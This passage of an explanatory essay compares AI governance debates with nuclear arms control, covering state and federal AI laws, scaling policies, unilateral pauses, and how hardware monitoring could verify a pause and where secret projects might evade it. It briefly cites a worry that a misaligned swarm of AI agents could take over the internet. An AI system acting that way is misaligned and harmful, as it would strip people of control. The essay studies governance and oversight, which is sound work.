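Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how to limit the pace. Amodei would let the government block a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability until its safeguards catch up. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. A cap would avoid some of those arguments, since an inspector can count chips without judging what a model might do, but it would slow safe research as well as dangerous research.

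### What the law requires

Three states have turned company policies into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

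Supporters of responsible scaling had hoped that company policies would become a model for legislation, and they did. But the states mostly copied the duty to have a policy without the duty to stop. California requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, but lets the company revise it as long as it publicly explains why. A developer can therefore remove a promise to pause from its framework without breaking the law.

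The three main proposals in Congress go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
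| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

In his November essay, Amodei asks for much of this, including federal rules that states can go beyond. None of the proposals would ban superintelligence or pause frontier development as a whole. A campaigner for a pause might still prefer the SAFE AI Act to anything the companies have promised, because a regulator that can limit the growth of capabilities could in principle set the limit at zero.

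Congress had passed none of them by 4 December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028. In September Amodei had worried that a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

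## How far the nuclear dispute matches the AI one

People on every side of the AI dispute cite nuclear history, and most of them pick the episodes that suit them. Those who want to stop development favour the Nuclear Freeze. In *Freeze AI!* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely attributes Randall Forsberg's success to a demand that was simple, ambitious and bilateral, and recommends her movement as a model. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March among the partners in a walkout planned for 20 October 2026. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) is scornful, and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the original freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

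Others who want strong limits on AI prefer the arms control treaties. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, concludes from the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 that governments hate giving up sovereignty, and from SALT that checking each other's weapons builds trust. It recommends that governments start with shared standards and outside audits, then work up to more ambitious measures. This gives SALT too much credit, since the number of American long-range warheads rose by more than half in the seven years after the first agreement.

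Most academic comparisons of nuclear weapons and AI address other questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past, in four categories: the early control of new technologies, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the categories is about how a movement should choose between stopping a technology and managing it. Hatz also found that earlier works tended to study the 1940s, when scientists were still considering whether to prevent the bomb, while more recent ones favour the inspectors and treaties of later decades. She thinks the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know when a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

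Nathan Matias read Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War arms control as a warning about the word "safety". He is suspicious of nearly everyone, including scientists who predict catastrophe, since frightening forecasts can also bring money and influence. He admits that his own case for independent evaluation is partly about who gets paid. His warning therefore doesn't favour either side of the AI dispute, but it is a good reason to ask what each would gain.

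### Whether scaling policies make development respectable

Arms control treaties obliged governments to give something up, even if it was only testing in the atmosphere. Since February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has committed the company to a delay only in two unlikely situations. In that respect, the legitimation argument is stronger against the policy than it was against most treaties.

The events of November 2026 support it further. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI research to be going twice as fast as before and AI itself to be the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an investigation by her colleagues at METR that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The company sold its shares that month and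 went on developing models. (The policy had not required the six-week training delay.)

Whether the threshold has been crossed is also open to dispute. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic had also been giving its researchers far more computing power. A company that wanted to delay crossing the threshold could defensibly choose the lower figure.

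But companies were already racing before anyone had written a scaling policy, so the policies can hardly have caused the race. Anthropic's policy also gave outsiders a standard to check the company against. Without its published definition of accelerated progress, Cotra could not have said that Anthropic had crossed that threshold.

There is also little sign that the scaling policies have reassured the public. The best nuclear evidence for the legitimation argument comes from the years after the 1963 test ban, when public concern collapsed. But people were demanding a freeze on AI three years after the first scaling policy. The policies seem to have had more effect on legislators, who left the duty to stop out of their legislation.

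### Whether partial laws lead to stronger ones

Some weak AI rules have given way to stronger ones, but this progress is easy to undo. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, says that experts' doubts about the voluntary guidelines of 2023 contributed to President Biden's executive order that October, which contained the first binding American safety rules for AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The states then passed their own laws, and Illinois required audits that California had not.

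Anthropic has asked for a rule it supported to become stricter. When it backed California's law, it described the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the total number of calculations used to train a model, as a starting point. In June 2026 it began recommending a tenth of that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the higher threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thought it trained models more efficiently. Defenders of small steps say rules should tighten in this way, though the lower threshold is so far only a recommendation.

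The first laws have not ended the pressure for more. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported in October that a group called Guardrails Action had threatened politicians with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. But the summer's incidents may explain this pressure better than the laws do. A treaty or law also satisfies people only if it deals with what they feared, as the 1963 test ban did with fallout, and a law that requires companies to publish a document doesn't remove any danger people had noticed.

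A more successful law might therefore be more dangerous to the movement. The partners in the October walkout included a nurses' union and the environmental group Food & Water Watch, as well as people who fear extinction. If Congress protected nurses' jobs and restricted data centres' use of water, some of the coalition could reasonably stop campaigning while companies kept working on superintelligence. Campaigners who want a halt have reason to make that demand separately, as the opponents of nuclear testing did after 1987.

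A ratification bargain in AI might be a weak federal law that cancelled stronger state laws in return for the companies' support. None of the three main proposals in Congress would do this.

### Whether stopping superintelligence is a freeze or abolition

A ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, looks much more like a freeze than like abolition. No government would have to scrap a superintelligence it already relies on, and no inspector would have to search for hidden ones. Existing models could stay in use, much as the Freeze would have left 50,000 warheads in place. Some specialists in nuclear diplomacy also see an advantage in acting early. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) presents an initiative to shape the technology "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

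The closest nuclear precedent is the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945, and it isn't encouraging. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret, but a 2015 study by Katja Grace, which Hatz cites, found that he had limited or ambiguous success.

A freeze on new AI models would not hold abilities at today's level. A warhead in storage doesn't improve, but people can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools, training it further or running more copies of it. Forsberg could also list the missiles and aircraft she wanted her freeze to stop, whereas people have not agreed on what counts as superintelligence.

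China could also object, as the Soviet Union did in 1964, that a freeze would keep it behind. According to Hatz, one study she reviewed concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's lead. Letting rivals catch up first would be fairer but would mean more development before the halt.

How long the ban lasts matters more than what it is called. A freeze of a few years only has to keep companies from taking the next step, while a permanent ban needs inspectors and governments that can still enforce it after decades of progress in computing. Abolishing nuclear weapons would need the same kind of institutions. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget something so valuable. She also considers the harm from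 too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. If she is right about both, campaigners can ask for a halt without settling when it should end, but some of the people they need to persuade oppose a halt because they fear it would never end.

### Moderates who build the thing they want to manage

Many of the leading moderates in AI run or work for the companies they want to restrain, whereas Thomas Schelling could advise a president about missiles without being in the business of selling them. McNamara thinks that AI experts as a group are closer to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were, and that private industry has much more influence over what counts as safe. As a rough measure of the difference, Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies around the world built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments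 built two.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons, who writes about nuclear policy, likens a chief executive's power to release an AI model to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. She grants that the harm from a model comes later, through what other people do with it. Another difference is that a president has to win an election.

Stopping would be expensive for these moderates. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The company could use some of that computing power to serve customers during a pause, but it would still have to judge for itself whether a danger justified falling behind its competitors. The Catholic bishops found it hard to withdraw their acceptance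 of deterrence even though they had much less to lose.

Their position does have one advantage over Schelling's, since they can stop something without first persuading a government. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a company might do this. The company would announce that it had stopped training frontier models, and perhaps stopped running smaller experiments too. It would move its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resume the paused work if its rivals did not follow. Since it would define the pause around its own teams, it could act sooner than a group of companies that first had to agree on a definition.

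This is close to what Erich Fromm proposed for the superpowers in 1960, when he borrowed Charles Osgood's idea of announcing a small sacrifice and waiting for the other side to respond. McNamara recommends Osgood's method to governments dealing with AI. It has never been properly tested between frontier companies, and the main difficulty would be telling whether a rival had really reciprocated. Irving himself warns that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence.

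Working for an AI developer doesn't determine what someone thinks, either. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) he counts the ability to restrain development as one of three things that safety requires. The conflict of interest is also easier to see than it was in 1968, when Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin wrote against missile defences and readers didn't know about their contracts. But knowing that Anthropic profits from its models does not help an outsider judge whether it has set a threshold too high.

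### Breakout from a pause

A government or company could join a pause and secretly keep building AI. Inspectors would be most likely to catch it by monitoring the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), one of whom works for PauseAI, propose a system for this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Most of the methods below are theirs.

| What to watch | How inspectors could do it | What might escape them |
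|---|---|---|
| Chips | A register of every advanced chip and its owner; limits on production and exports | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the register began |
| Data centres | Checks on customers, power use and the site itself | Small sites, or one project spread over many |
| Training runs | Usage records; chips that need regular new licences or stop at a set number of operations | Runs below the limit, or on older chips without locks |
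| Models and methods | Evaluators inside the companies | Stolen or downloaded models; new algorithms |

Some of the chip locks don't exist yet. Still, few companies can make the chips, and Mauricio Baker, in a study Hatz describes, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare in time. Other researchers Hatz reviews point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear power station can run without making bomb-grade material, whereas nothing similar separates a peaceful AI model from a harmful one. Also, nobody can recall a model after its release.

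Proposals to limit AI often count a data centre as large if it can do 10²⁰ operations a second, and cap a training run at 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, a data centre with a tenth of that capacity could reach the cap in under twelve days without counting as large.

A bigger difficulty is that the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By contrast, physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, so a cheater who waits ten years will still need almost as much.

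Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, and that requirement falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that a cheater trains for 100 days on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a leading chip achieved in 2023.

| Years into the pause | Operations needed | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | about 290,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
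| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | about 3,600 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | about 400 |

A limit of 10²⁶ would stop allowing for this soon after the second year, and a limit of 10²⁵ soon after the fourth. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that progress would make any fixed limit outdated. They want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever tests show that a model has reached the same abilities with less computing power. That would help, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

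Kaplan's figures worried people who had been designing such agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion the next day, backslashN pointed out that one proposal, called Plan A, would let everyone publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every data centre big enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so the pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed, because the figures covered only "most" models and the strongest ones could have used more computation. He guessed that one of Anthropic's best had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it.

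The example may also exaggerate how quickly a small project would benefit, because some improvements work well only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that saves almost no computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A cheater with a few hundred chips might therefore gain little from methods that the large companies had developed for themselves.

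Finding better algorithms also requires computing power for experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors could therefore slow this work by limiting the computing power available for it. In the model Tadepalli uses, a tenfold increase in both research labour and computing power makes progress ten times faster, but a tenfold increase in labour alone makes it only about 3.5 times faster. A pause that limited research as well as large training runs would therefore last longer than one that limited only the runs. It would also be harder to enforce, since a small experiment looks much like any other use of the chips.

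Limits based on ability would avoid some of this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on limits to loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but says other rules would have to cover the drawbacks of a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns later in training, when it practises writing code and solving problems, and no one can measure the loss of a model they don't know exists.

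AI weakens the other protection, whistle-blowers, because a secret project in which AI does most of the research might need only a few people.

Governments could be less tempted to cheat on an AI pause than on nuclear abolition, because anyone who believes that superintelligence would escape human control has no reason to build it secretly. But governments would need to share that belief, and Hatz finds no agreement among them about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. If some still thought they could control superintelligence, a pause would have to rely on inspectors, who would be looking for 400 chips by the sixth year of this example. Holden Karnofsky thought his ideal pause might take decades.
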